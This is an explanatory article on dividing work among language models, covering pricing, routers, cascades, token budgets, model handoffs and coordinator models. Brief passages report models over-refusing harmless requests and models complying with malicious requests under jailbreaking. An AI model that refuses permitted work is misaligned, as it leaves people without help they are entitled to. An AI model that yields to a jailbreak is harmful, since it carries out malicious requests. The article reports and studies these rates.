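# Routing tasks among several language models to balance capability, safety and cost

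## How work is divided among several language models

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and decline some requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many AI services use more than one model, even though each service looks like a single system to its users. A company may use a small, cheap model for routine questions and a large one for hard questions. It may also have one model plan a job that several others carry out, or move a request about computer viruses to a model less able to do damage. The models a system can choose from are called its pool.

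Dividing work among several models makes sense only because the models differ. The most important differences are price, speed, skill and how readily a model refuses requests.

### How the models in a pool differ

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI calculates the charge for a request by multiplying the number of tokens of each type by the rate for that type, then adding the results. Output tokens have a higher rate than input tokens. Input that the model has recently processed, known as cached input, gets a discount.

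The price lists in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* show how much prices differed between models from the same company in November 2026. The last column below uses those prices to calculate the cost of a 500-token summary of an average web page, which Anthropic estimates at about 2,500 tokens.

| Provider | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One web page summary |
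|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 4 cents |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 2 cents |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 1 cent |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.05 cents |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 4 cents |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 1 cent |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.05 cents |

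At both companies, the most expensive model in the table costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. Differences in model size explain much of a gap like this. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about ten times the computation for the same text. Prices also reflect margins and competition, so they follow size only loosely.

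Bigger models also tend to be slower. In *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, a comparison of slightly older models by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, the small model wrote 109 tokens a second and the large one wrote 65. But the large model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence measure, while the small one scored 17.

A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude models explained*, advises starting with the strongest generally available model, partly because a capable model often needs fewer turns and less thinking to get a task right. According to the guide, none of the company's models specialises in finance or science, but the more capable ones can reliably handle harder problems. In a pool that mixes several developers' models, the choice of model can matter even if they all cost the same, because their strengths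 may differ by field. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 small models of similar size and found that different ones led in different fields. Qwen3-8B was among the leaders in mathematics, and Qwen-Coder in programming.

Models also differ in what they refuse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and now old. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied harmfully with 29.71% of toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both, and Airavata did badly on both. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute refusal behavior mainly to the training that follows the initial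 text-prediction stage, and less to size, because it was more alike within a developer's model family than between families.

Attempts to get around a model's training, known as jailbreaking, can widen the gap between models. In a 2025 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Two products built on the same model can also behave differently. Anthropic sells its strongest model as Claude Mythos to approved organisations and, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable to everyone else.

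### Four ways to combine them

A router picks one model from the pool for each request before any model has written an answer. The router might be a simple rule, such as sending every short question to the small model, or a trained classifier that estimates each model's chance of success. Only the chosen model runs, so routing adds little cost or delay. Its weakness is that the router must estimate how hard a question is without any model's answer to go on.

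A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. The check gives the system extra information for choosing a model, but on a hard request the operator pays for two answers and a check, and the user waits for all of them. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, note that production systems often use a router and a cascade together.

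Another arrangement sends the same question to several models and combines their answers. The system may take a majority vote, have another model choose the best answer, or merge several answers into one. This can correct the mistakes of individual models, but every request incurs the cost of running all of them. *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of routing by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, excludes such methods from its definition of routing because they put performance ahead of cost.

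In the fourth arrangement, a model called a coordinator splits a task into subtasks, assigns them to other models, called workers, and combines the results. Many papers call the coordinator an orchestrator. To produce a market report, it might have one worker search for figures, another do the calculations and a third write the draft. Unlike routers and cascades, which leave the request whole, a coordinator must decide how to divide it, and a bad division can spoil the result even if every worker does its part well.

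All four differ from a "mixture of experts", which is a design for the inside of one model. For each input, a small gating layer selects a few of the model's many subnetworks (the "experts"), so that only part of the network runs. Varangot-Reille and colleagues point out that developers train the experts and the gate together and that the set of experts is fixed after training. A router is outside the models and can choose among them based on price or whether a provider's service is available. Its operator can add a new model to the pool at any time. The pool can include models that use a mixture of experts internally.

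### The common objective

Most of the literature on routing treats the choice of model as a problem of optimisation. For a request *x*, the system should choose the model *m* that maximises

*Q*(*m*, *x*) − *λ* × *C*(*m*, *x*), subject to *H*(*m*, *x*) ≤ *h*.

*Q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer, such as its chance of being correct. *C* is the predicted cost, *H* is the predicted harm, and *h* is the most harm the operator will accept. The weight *λ* (lambda) converts cost into units of quality. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the operator, each extra cent must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least two percentage points, so *λ* is 0.02 for each cent. A model that costs 9 cents more than another is then worth calling only if it raises that chance by more than 18 points.

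Varangot-Reille and colleagues write the quality and cost terms in this form and cap the cost of each request. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, use a close variant and explain that an operator who wants the best quality within a total budget can replace the budget with a penalty on spending, set by *λ*. Raising *λ* step by step shows the best quality available at each level of cost.

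The cost term is less simple than a price list suggests, because of the discount on cached input. To estimate the cost of a reply, Xue and colleagues take the input tokens times the input price, subtract the discount on whatever part of the conversation the model still has in its cache, and add the output tokens times the output price. The correction can reverse the ranking of two models. Take a conversation of 50,000 tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 has in its cache. At Anthropic's rates, Opus can reread it for 1 cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has half the list price, but it would have to read the conversation from the beginning, for 10 cents. (Haiku 5.5 would still be cheaper than either, at half a cent.)

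The quality of an answer also depends on the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may write for one request. With a small budget, a model may run out of tokens before it finishes answering a hard problem. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) therefore describes a router that predicts how likely a model is to finish its answer within a given budget, then chooses the model and the budget together.

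Researchers disagree more about the harm term. The router in *Rethinking Quality* predicts the usefulness and security of each possible answer separately, and weights security according to the request. Under this weighting, a large enough gain in usefulness or saving in cost can outweigh some added risk that a strict limit would forbid. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, study routers that pick the model with the lowest predicted harm. They show that this rule doesn't account for how often a model refuses harmless requests. In one of their pools, the least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

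A strict limit on an average can still allow serious failures for some users or requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a cheap model can meet a target of 99% of the best model's quality across all traffic and still fail one small group of users completely. The paper proposes a separate limit for each group the operator wants to protect, defined for example by language or type of use, but this requires measuring quality in every group. The same reasoning applies to harm, which is often concentrated in a few kinds of request.

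Many systems estimate *H* with a guard classifier, a smaller model that classifies a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Safety routing chooses the model for a request by its risk, not only by its difficulty or price. In one form, called fallback, a less capable model answers any request that the classifier flags. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. A common measure of the harm that still gets through is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test cases in which the system does the harmful thing.

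### Three baselines

A router's score means little on its own, so Li and colleagues compare it with three baselines. Random choice picks a model at random for each request, and a router that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful. The best single model baseline sends every request to the model with the highest average score. The oracle is a hypothetical router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if there is one, and the cheapest of these if there are several. Nobody can build an oracle, because it would have to know the answers in advance, but its score is the highest that choosing among these models could achieve.

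*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports the benchmark's average scores for the pool of 20 small models: 48.79 for random choice, 68.01 for the best single model and 91.64 for the oracle. The gap between the best single model and the oracle is the main argument for routing, because it means that on many questions the best model overall was wrong while another model in the pool was right. These scores don't show how much of that gap a real router can close.

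How the best single model is chosen can also bias its comparison with a router. Li and colleagues choose it by its results on the evaluation data. Bhatti and Vaddina object that an operator has to choose a model before the requests arrive, so they recommend choosing the baseline on separate data. Otherwise the comparison favors the single model, and in their safety tests this bias was much larger when the test requests came from categories absent from the separate data.

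### An example with 1,000 requests

A small calculation shows how using several models produces a gain. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. A small model costs 1 cent per request and solves 800 of them. A large model costs 10 cents per request and solves 950, including all 800 that the small model solves. Sending every request to the large model costs $100, and sending every request to the small model costs $10.

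Now let the system send 70% of the requests, picked at random, to the small model:

- Cost: 700 × 1 cent + 300 × 10 cents = $7 + $30 = $37.
- Solved: 700 × 80% + 300 × 95% = 560 + 285 = 845.

The bill falls by 63%, but 105 requests that the large model would have solved now fail.

A cascade can do better at almost the same cost. The small model answers every request, and a checker that costs 0.2 cents per request examines each answer. The checker escalates 180 of the small model's 200 wrong answers (90%) and 80 of its 800 correct ones (10%), so the large model receives 260 requests.

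- Cost: 1,000 × 1 cent + 1,000 × 0.2 cents + 260 × 10 cents = $10 + $2 + $26 = $38.
- Solved: the 720 right answers that the checker lets through, plus the 80 that it escalates needlessly and the large model solves again, plus the errors that the large model repairs. The large model can solve 150 of the 200 requests that defeat the small one, or three in four. If the same holds for the 180 that the checker catches, it repairs 135. The total is 720 + 80 + 135 = 935.

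The table adds the baselines. Each solved request is worth 50 cents, as in the earlier illustration of *λ*. The oracle sends 150 requests to the large model and the rest to the small one, including the 50 that neither model can solve.

| Arrangement | Cost | Solved | Value of solved requests minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | $10 | 800 | $390 |
| Large model alone (the best single model) | $100 | 950 | $375 |
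| Random choice, half to each | $55 | 875 | $382.50 |
| Random choice, 70% to the small model | $37 | 845 | $385.50 |
| Cascade | $38 | 935 | $429.50 |
| Oracle | $23.50 | 950 | $451.50 |

The random 70/30 split calls the large model 300 times and the cascade calls it 260 times, yet the cascade solves 90 more requests. The gain comes from predicting which answers are wrong. A call to the large model adds 0.52 solved requests on average when the checker triggers it, compared with 0.15 when the request is chosen at random. If the checker chose 260 requests at random, the cascade would still cost $38 but would solve only 839, fewer than the random split solves for $37.

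To solve 935 requests by choosing models at random, the system would have to send 900 to the large model, at a cost of $91, so the cascade saves 58%. Real predictions may save much less. In an experiment on a multiple-choice test in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, predicting which questions needed the costlier model saved 12% to 19% of the computation, compared with random mixing at the same error rate. The example also favours the large model by assuming that it solves everything the small one solves. No combination of the two can therefore solve more than 950 requests, and combining them can only save money. A pool whose models fail on different questions could in principle solve more requests than its best member.

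People who build and study these systems draw five different conclusions from such trade-offs. The first is that each request should go to the cheapest model that can handle it. The second is that a coordinator that divides a task among specialised models brings larger gains. The third is that one strong model is better than either, because it is simpler and often no more expensive once the whole task is counted. The fourth is that risk should come first, so the system should switch models when a request looks dangerous. The fifth is that combining models creates new risks, because every router, checker and handover adds a part that can fail or be attacked.

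## The case for sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

Supporters of routing point out that many ordinary requests are simple enough for a small model. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a product announcement from November 2026, makes the same point about agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. One task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them routine, such as choosing the next tool or summarising the last tool's output.

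A more expensive model may do only slightly better, even on hard tasks. In *HyDRA*, Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) ran five models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. GPT-5.4-mini, the cheapest, solved 69.4% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive, solved 74.2% and cost nearly five times as much. An oracle, which always picks a model that can solve the problem if there is one, solved 86.2%, so choosing the right model for each problem could in principle improve results as well as save money.

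Garg and colleagues at Microsoft say that the strongest models in a production pool cost 10 to 50 times as much as the lightest. If all requests are the same length, the small model costs a fortieth as much as the large one, and a router sends it 60% of the traffic, the bill falls by 58.5%. If the small model cost only a hundredth as much, the bill would fall by 59.4%. Once the price gap is wide, the saving is roughly the share of traffic that the router can safely move, so the case for routing depends on how well the router can identify easy requests.

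Making that prediction takes little compute or time. The router in *HyDRA* uses a language model with 149 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and adds about 55 milliseconds to each request. Predicting accurately is harder, and researchers have tried several approaches.

### Cascades

FrugalGPT, a cascade that Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed in 2023, tries the cheapest model first. A small scoring model grades each answer, and the system tries more expensive models in turn until a grade passes a threshold. It therefore doesn't need to predict a request's difficulty in advance.

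Like *λ*, the right threshold depends on what a correct answer is worth. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a 10-cent call to the large model is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the system should keep any answer from the cheaper model that has at least a 75% chance of being correct.

Because each extra model adds delay, newer systems for agents decide whether to switch models before the answer is finished. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) monitors a cheap model and estimates at each step whether a stronger one should take over, using features of the task, the time elapsed and measurements of how the work is going. It solved 151 of 274 tasks in one test on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A router that used the same initial information to choose a model before the work began solved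 106, at a slightly higher cost. Evidently, the early steps of an attempt provide information about difficulty that is missing from the request.

### Routers trained on preferences

A router that chooses in advance needs examples of which requests are hard. RouteLLM (2024) took them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The router learns from these votes to estimate the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. It sends a request to the strong model when that chance is above a threshold, which the operator can raise to save money.

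RouteLLM became a standard baseline, and newer routers often beat it. Garg and colleagues object that it learns about particular models, so the operator must retrain it whenever the pool of models changes, which they say happens monthly. They also object that it places every request on a single scale from easy to hard, although one request may need careful reasoning and almost no code, while another needs the reverse.

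Their own router, which runs in the chat feature of Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot, predicts how much of four skills a request needs: reasoning, writing code, debugging and using tools. A separate file lists each model's ability in each skill. The router then calculates how far each model falls short:

shortfall(*m*) = Σ *w*ₖ × max(0, *r*ₖ − *c*ₘ,ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the request's need for skill *k*, *c*ₘ,ₖ is model *m*'s ability in that skill, and *w*ₖ is the weight the operator gives it. If a request needs 0.6 in reasoning and 0.5 in debugging, a model with 0.5 in reasoning and 0.9 in debugging has a shortfall of 0.1 when both weights are 1, because its surplus in debugging does not offset its weaker reasoning. The router picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a set tolerance. The operator can add a model by editing the file, without changing the router.

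Grades from a model replaced human votes as the training data. A cheap model and a strong one answered the same requests from Copilot users, and a third model graded both answers on each skill. The researchers measured a request's need for each skill by how far the strong model outscored the cheap one. When a request depended on files they could not reconstruct, they assumed a high need for every skill, which pushes the router towards stronger models.

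At one setting, the router solved 74.0% of SWE-bench Verified for 54% less than Sonnet alone. Sonnet was an expensive choice, though, and using GPT-5.3 Codex for every problem solved 73.4% for 57% less than Sonnet. Most of the saving was therefore available from just picking a better-value model. In a live trial with close to a million users in each group, Microsoft estimated that the router cut serving costs by 7% to 20% on the requests it handled, and found no statistically significant harm to the measures of user experience it tracked.

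### Similarity to past requests

A simpler method is to look up how each model did on similar requests. *RouterEval* (2025) describes a router that converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The router finds the *K* nearest past requests for which it has every model's score, averages each model's scores on them, and picks the model with the highest average. To account for price, an operator can subtract a penalty from each average before the router picks. In *RouterBench* (2024), a collection of recorded answers from 11 models, this kind of router worked best with *K* set to 40.

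*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour routing matched or outperformed more complex learned routers. Its performance also fell less on requests unlike the training data, by 2.63 points compared with 6.67 for the complex methods. When a request's neighbours are unusually far away, the router can fall back on a safer choice. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared nearest-neighbour routing with 11 other routers and found that training improved the ranking of models for each request by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

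These results support the case for routing, since an operator can build a competitive router with little more than a table of past scores. But if a dozen different methods extract about the same amount of information from the text of a request, a cleverer method may not extract much more.

One reason may be that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar difficulty. "Is 91 a prime number?" looks like the same question about a 40-digit number, which is harder to answer. *VDAR-Router* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing written analyses of what makes each request difficult, instead of the requests themselves.

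LiteLLM, which makes routing software, tested whether such predictions beat chance. Its *Auto Routing Benchmark* used three Gemini models and a control that shuffled the router's choices, so each model received the same share of requests but not the same ones. The similarity router saved about 58% and correctly answered 82 of 90 questions that had definite answers, and its overall quality was significantly better than the control's. A router that scored complexity by fixed rules got 71 right and was not significantly better than the shuffled control. So difficulty is predictable to some extent, but routing by sensible-sounding rules can do no better than chance.

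### Learning from the chosen model's result

All these routers need training data in which several models answer the same request. Collecting it is expensive, and it goes out of date when the pool or the traffic changes. A deployed system normally calls only one model per request, so it gets no data on how the others would have answered. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines and sees only the payout of the one played. The router needs to try models other than the one that looks best so far, because otherwise it may miss that another has become better, but trying them too often wastes money.

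Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, apply a standard method for balancing the two. Their router works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts the reward from each model. The reward is *q* × exp(−*λc*), where *q* is the quality of the answer and *c* is its cost on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1.
2. The router adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for combinations of request and model unlike those it has already tried.
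3. A second part of the network estimates whether experimenting is worthwhile for this request. If so, the router picks the model with the highest total. Otherwise it ignores the bonus and picks the highest predicted reward.
4. The router records the result of that one choice, and the network retrains on the accumulated results after each batch of requests.

Tsai and Tran simulated this with the 36,497 recorded requests in RouterBench, divided into 20 batches. Their router earned an average reward of about 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for always choosing the cheapest model. It spent about 33% as much as a policy that always sought the highest quality, but gave noticeably worse answers. It also easily beat a version of RouteLLM, but that result is weak evidence because Tsai and Tran made RouteLLM choose between the models with the highest and lowest average reward, which a sensible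 operator would not pair.

In the simulation, every answer already had a quality score, but real users seldom grade answers and may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently. An operator would have to use a substitute measure, such as whether the user rephrased the question or whether code passed its tests, and training would optimize the router for that measure.

### R2-Router: choosing a model and a token budget

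The methods so far give each model one expected quality and one expected cost for a request. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-ROUTER* that this rules out strong models too early. An expensive model may cost too much if it writes 2,000 tokens, but it could give a good answer in 300. Their router therefore represents each model with a curve that shows how quality rises with its token limit.

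For a request *x*, R2-Router chooses the model *M* and token budget *b* that maximise

(1 − *λ*) × *Q*(*x*, *M*, *b*) − *λ* × *C*(*M*, *b*).

*Q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer within that budget. *C* is the budget times the model's price per output token. The weight *λ* runs from 0, where only quality matters, to 1, where only cost matters. Dividing by (1 − *λ*) gives the usual objective of quality minus weighted cost, so the only new element is the budget.

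Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer is worth 5 cents, and that output costs $0.50 per million tokens from a small model and $20 from a large one.

| Option | Chance of a correct answer | Output cost | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2,000 tokens | 60% | 0.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Large model, 2,000 tokens | 95% | 4 cents | 0.75 cents |
| Large model, 300 tokens | 85% | 0.6 cents | 3.65 cents |

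An ordinary router compares the first two rows and picks the small model. R2-Router can also consider the third, which is best.

To train the router, Xue and colleagues collected 30,968 questions from six benchmarks and had 15 open models answer each one at 16 token budgets, from 10 to 4,000. Another model graded the answers. In a check on 500 answers, its grades correlated at 0.82 with human experts' grades. The router converts a new question into an embedding, and a small neural network for each combination of model and budget predicts the grade. The router then compares all 240 combinations, picks one, and adds an instruction such as "use at most 300 tokens" to the request. Training took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and choosing a model takes less than 0.4 seconds.

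R2-Router reached an average quality of 0.8 out of 1 at a quarter to a fifth of the cost of the older routers. Its advantage was smaller on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on science and technical questions, it could match the best single model on other subjects at a relative cost of 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the next best router. R2-Router led a public leaderboard of routers when the paper was accepted.

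Xue and colleagues prove that choosing among models and budgets never does worse than choosing among models alone, since the larger set of options includes the smaller one. This holds if routing uses the true quality of each option. If it uses estimates, each extra option adds a chance of picking one whose quality is overestimated, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Xue and colleagues tested whether R2-Router's gain comes simply from asking for shorter answers. They added a request for brevity to the older routers' prompts, and R2-Router kept its lead. But the older routers still used cost estimates from before the change, so they continued to avoid the large models. Retraining them on short answers would have been a stricter test. The main experiments also limited answers to 4,000 tokens, and a budget on output saves little when most of the bill is for input, as it can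 be in long conversations.

### Long conversations

Routing is harder in a conversation because the router has to know what the user is referring to before it can judge difficulty. In *MultiTurnRoute*, Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" A router that reads only the last message misses the medical context, but if it reads the whole conversation, a long block of earlier code can outweigh an unrelated new question. In their test set from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 58.7% of the messages depended heavily on what came before.

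The Chain-of-Route router keeps a compact summary of the conversation and learns how much weight to give it for each message. It also tracks how much of the conversation each model has in its cache, because cached input is discounted. Cost estimates that ignore this discount get steadily worse as the conversation continues. Their average error was about 15% at the first message, the same as with cache tracking, but had reached about 95% by the sixth.

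On WildChat, Chain-of-Route could match the strongest model's quality at a relative cost of 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the next best router. Its advantage grew with the length of the conversation:

| Length of conversation | Chain-of-Route | Best router that reads only the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 3–4 turns | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 5–7 turns | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 8 or more turns | 0.45 | 0.92 |

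All five models in this test came from one developer's Qwen3 family, though Xue and colleagues report that the router also performed best in a pool with models from other developers. A more serious limitation is that the users' messages were recorded beforehand, so a bad answer could not lead to a confused follow-up question. The *MultiTurnRoute* platform includes a simulated user for experiments in which the model's answers affect what the user says next.

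Losing a cache matters less when the new model is much cheaper. In the earlier example of a 50,000-token conversation cached by Claude Opus 5.5, moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs an extra 9 cents upfront. Sonnet's output is $10 cheaper per million tokens, so it must write 9,000 tokens to recover that cost, ignoring any savings on later input. Moving to Claude Haiku 5.5 saves money immediately. A router should therefore be slow to switch between models with similar prices, but it can ignore the cache when the alternative is far cheaper.

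Research on agents is mixed on whether to switch models during a task. *TurnCost* (2026) criticises three agent routers for leaving the cache out of their cost calculations, and notes that a fourth, TRACE-Router, picks one model at the start of a task and keeps it. But *Switchcraft* (2026) counted cached prices for agents that call software tools and still found it best to choose a model afresh at every turn. Staying with the current model while it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more for similar accuracy. Choosing only at the first turn saved 19% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

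### Switching in the middle of a task

Starting with a cheap model is riskier when each step builds on the last. A weak model may misread a bug, edit the wrong file and leave a long record of mistaken reasoning for the model that replaces it. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues measured this harm in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), using 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheap and a strong model from each of two companies (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol) and switched between the models in each pair at seven points.

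The table shows the average results when the cheap model started. It covers only tasks that were still running when the switch came.

| Arrangement | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Switch, passing on the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
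| Switch, passing on only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Discard the cheap model's work and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Passing on the full record, the usual method, recovered less than half of the strong model's advantage in both pairs. For Claude, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again would have been cheaper and better. The strong models did better when they received the edited files without the reasoning behind them, which suggests that the record misled them.

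Haiku's price per token is low, but it took 80 steps on average while Opus took 31, so its cost per task was more than half of Opus's. With a gap that small, even a modest penalty for switching cancels the savings. Luna cost only about an eighth as much as Sol, and switching from Luna to Sol with the full record was at least cheaper than using Sol throughout. Switching with only the edited files solved far more tasks than switching with the full record, but cost slightly more than using Sol alone.

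These figures make a cascade look worse than it would be in practice. The table leaves out tasks that the cheap model finished quickly, which are the ones where starting with it saves the most. The switches also came at preset points, regardless of how well the cheap model was doing.

Switching from a stronger model to a weaker one worked better. When Opus started and Haiku finished, the pair solved 65.6% of the tasks at $0.51 each. Haiku alone solved 54.6% at $0.41, and Opus alone solved 75.8% at $0.85. Sol followed by Luna solved 81.0% and cost about 13% less than Sol alone, which solved 85.8%. Passing on the record of the earlier work helped in this direction, since the weaker model did worse without it. For agents, the cheapest adequate choice may be a strong model for the early decisions and a cheap one for the rest.

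Many coding tools already divide work among models, though by type of job instead of by a prediction for each request. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found ten that used several models and two that used only one. The main motive for using several was cost. Aider, for example, uses a weaker model to write summaries and commit messages.

### What sellers report

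Large companies now sell routing as a service. Microsoft's router chooses from more than 40 models. It first removes any that cannot handle the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to the customer's preference for quality, cost or a balance of the two. A preview feature keeps a conversation on the same model while the cache is probably still available and the model's expected quality is close to that of the alternatives.

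Garg and colleagues tested an earlier version of this router against their own. The earlier version's quality mode achieved 82.9% of the oracle's score and cost 36% less than the most expensive model. Its balanced mode achieved 76.0% and cost 66% less. Using GPT-5-mini for every request achieved 73.2% and cost 90% less, so the balanced mode scored less than three points higher but cost more than three times as much. These are Microsoft's own figures.

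Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, announced a competing product in September 2026 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Cloudflare also reported cutting the bill for its internal code reviewer by 68%, in *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), but that saving came from both routing and better use of caching.

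Whether a ten-point drop in the success rate is acceptable depends on the work. The router saves two-thirds of Opus's cost on every request but succeeds on one fewer request in every ten, so it comes out ahead only if a success is worth less than about 6.7 times Opus's cost per request. For a request that costs 2 cents with Opus, that is 13 cents. A company that sorts millions of routine messages might accept the lower success rate, but a programmer whose time is worth a dollar a minute would not.

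InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether the classifier can track stakes through a long agent session. A message such as "yes, go ahead" is short and simple, so a router that processes it alone would send it to the cheapest model, even if the user is approving the deletion of a database.

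## The case for a coordinator that divides tasks among specialised models

A router sends each request whole to one model, so even a router that always picks the best model fails if no single model can handle the entire request. Supporters of coordinators argue that dividing the request among models removes this limit. Models have different strengths, and one task may need several of those strengths.

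Suppose a task requires both correct planning and correct coding. Model A gets the planning right 90% of the time and the coding right 60% of the time, and model B is the reverse. Either model alone completes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of tasks. If their successes are independent, at least one of them completes the task 79% of the time, which is the score of an oracle that picks the better model for each task. A coordinator that gives the planning to A and the coding to B completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The models have to differ for this to work, since B would add nothing if A were better at both parts. The handover also has to be reliable, because the pair would do worse than either model alone if more than a third of handovers spoiled the work.

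The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, gives the fullest version of this argument. According to the report, past GPT models often led in mathematics, while Claude Opus models specialised in software engineering and cybersecurity. Even within competitive programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro can be particularly good at implementing known algorithms, and GPT models at combining several algorithmic ideas. Earlier systems often combined models in fixed patterns designed by hand, such as rounds of debate. Sakana AI instead trains a coordinator to work out a suitable pattern for each request.

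### The Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, describe a coordinator with 7 billion parameters that directs much larger models. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan, called a workflow, of up to five steps. Each step specifies three things:

- a subtask, written as an instruction in ordinary language;
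- the worker that will carry it out;
- an access list of the earlier results that this worker may see.

The result of the last step becomes the answer to the question.

In one example, the question asks for a program that counts the "complete" stretches of a list, meaning the unbroken stretches that contain every distinct value in the list. The list 1, 2, 2 has two of them: "1, 2" and "1, 2, 2". The Conductor wrote this workflow:

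| Step | Subtask | Worker | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop an efficient algorithm for counting the stretches | Model 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | Implement that algorithm in Python | Model 0 | All earlier results |

Access lists make other arrangements possible. Two workers with empty lists will attempt a problem independently, and a third that can see both attempts can settle any disagreement.

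The Conductor learned to write workflows through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. A workflow earns 0 if the software cannot read it as a list of steps, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is correct. For each question, the Conductor writes a group of workflows, and the workers carry out all of them. Training then compares each workflow's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

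advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If four workflows earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The two correct workflows each have an advantage of 0.9, the wrong one −0.3 and the unreadable one −1.5. Training changes only the Conductor, making it more likely to write workflows like the first two and less likely to write ones like the others.

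Training the Conductor took only 960 problems and 200 rounds. Early on, it gave sensible subtasks but did not assign workers to check each other's results. By the end, it used planners and checkers, and it wrote longer workflows for programming problems than for multiple-choice questions. Its workflows averaged three steps, even though the reward has no cost term. A five-step workflow that calls the most expensive models earns the same reward as one cheap call that gets the same answer.

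Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On each of the seven benchmarks, it beat the best worker by between 0.35 and 2.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its average score across the benchmarks was 77.3, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model.

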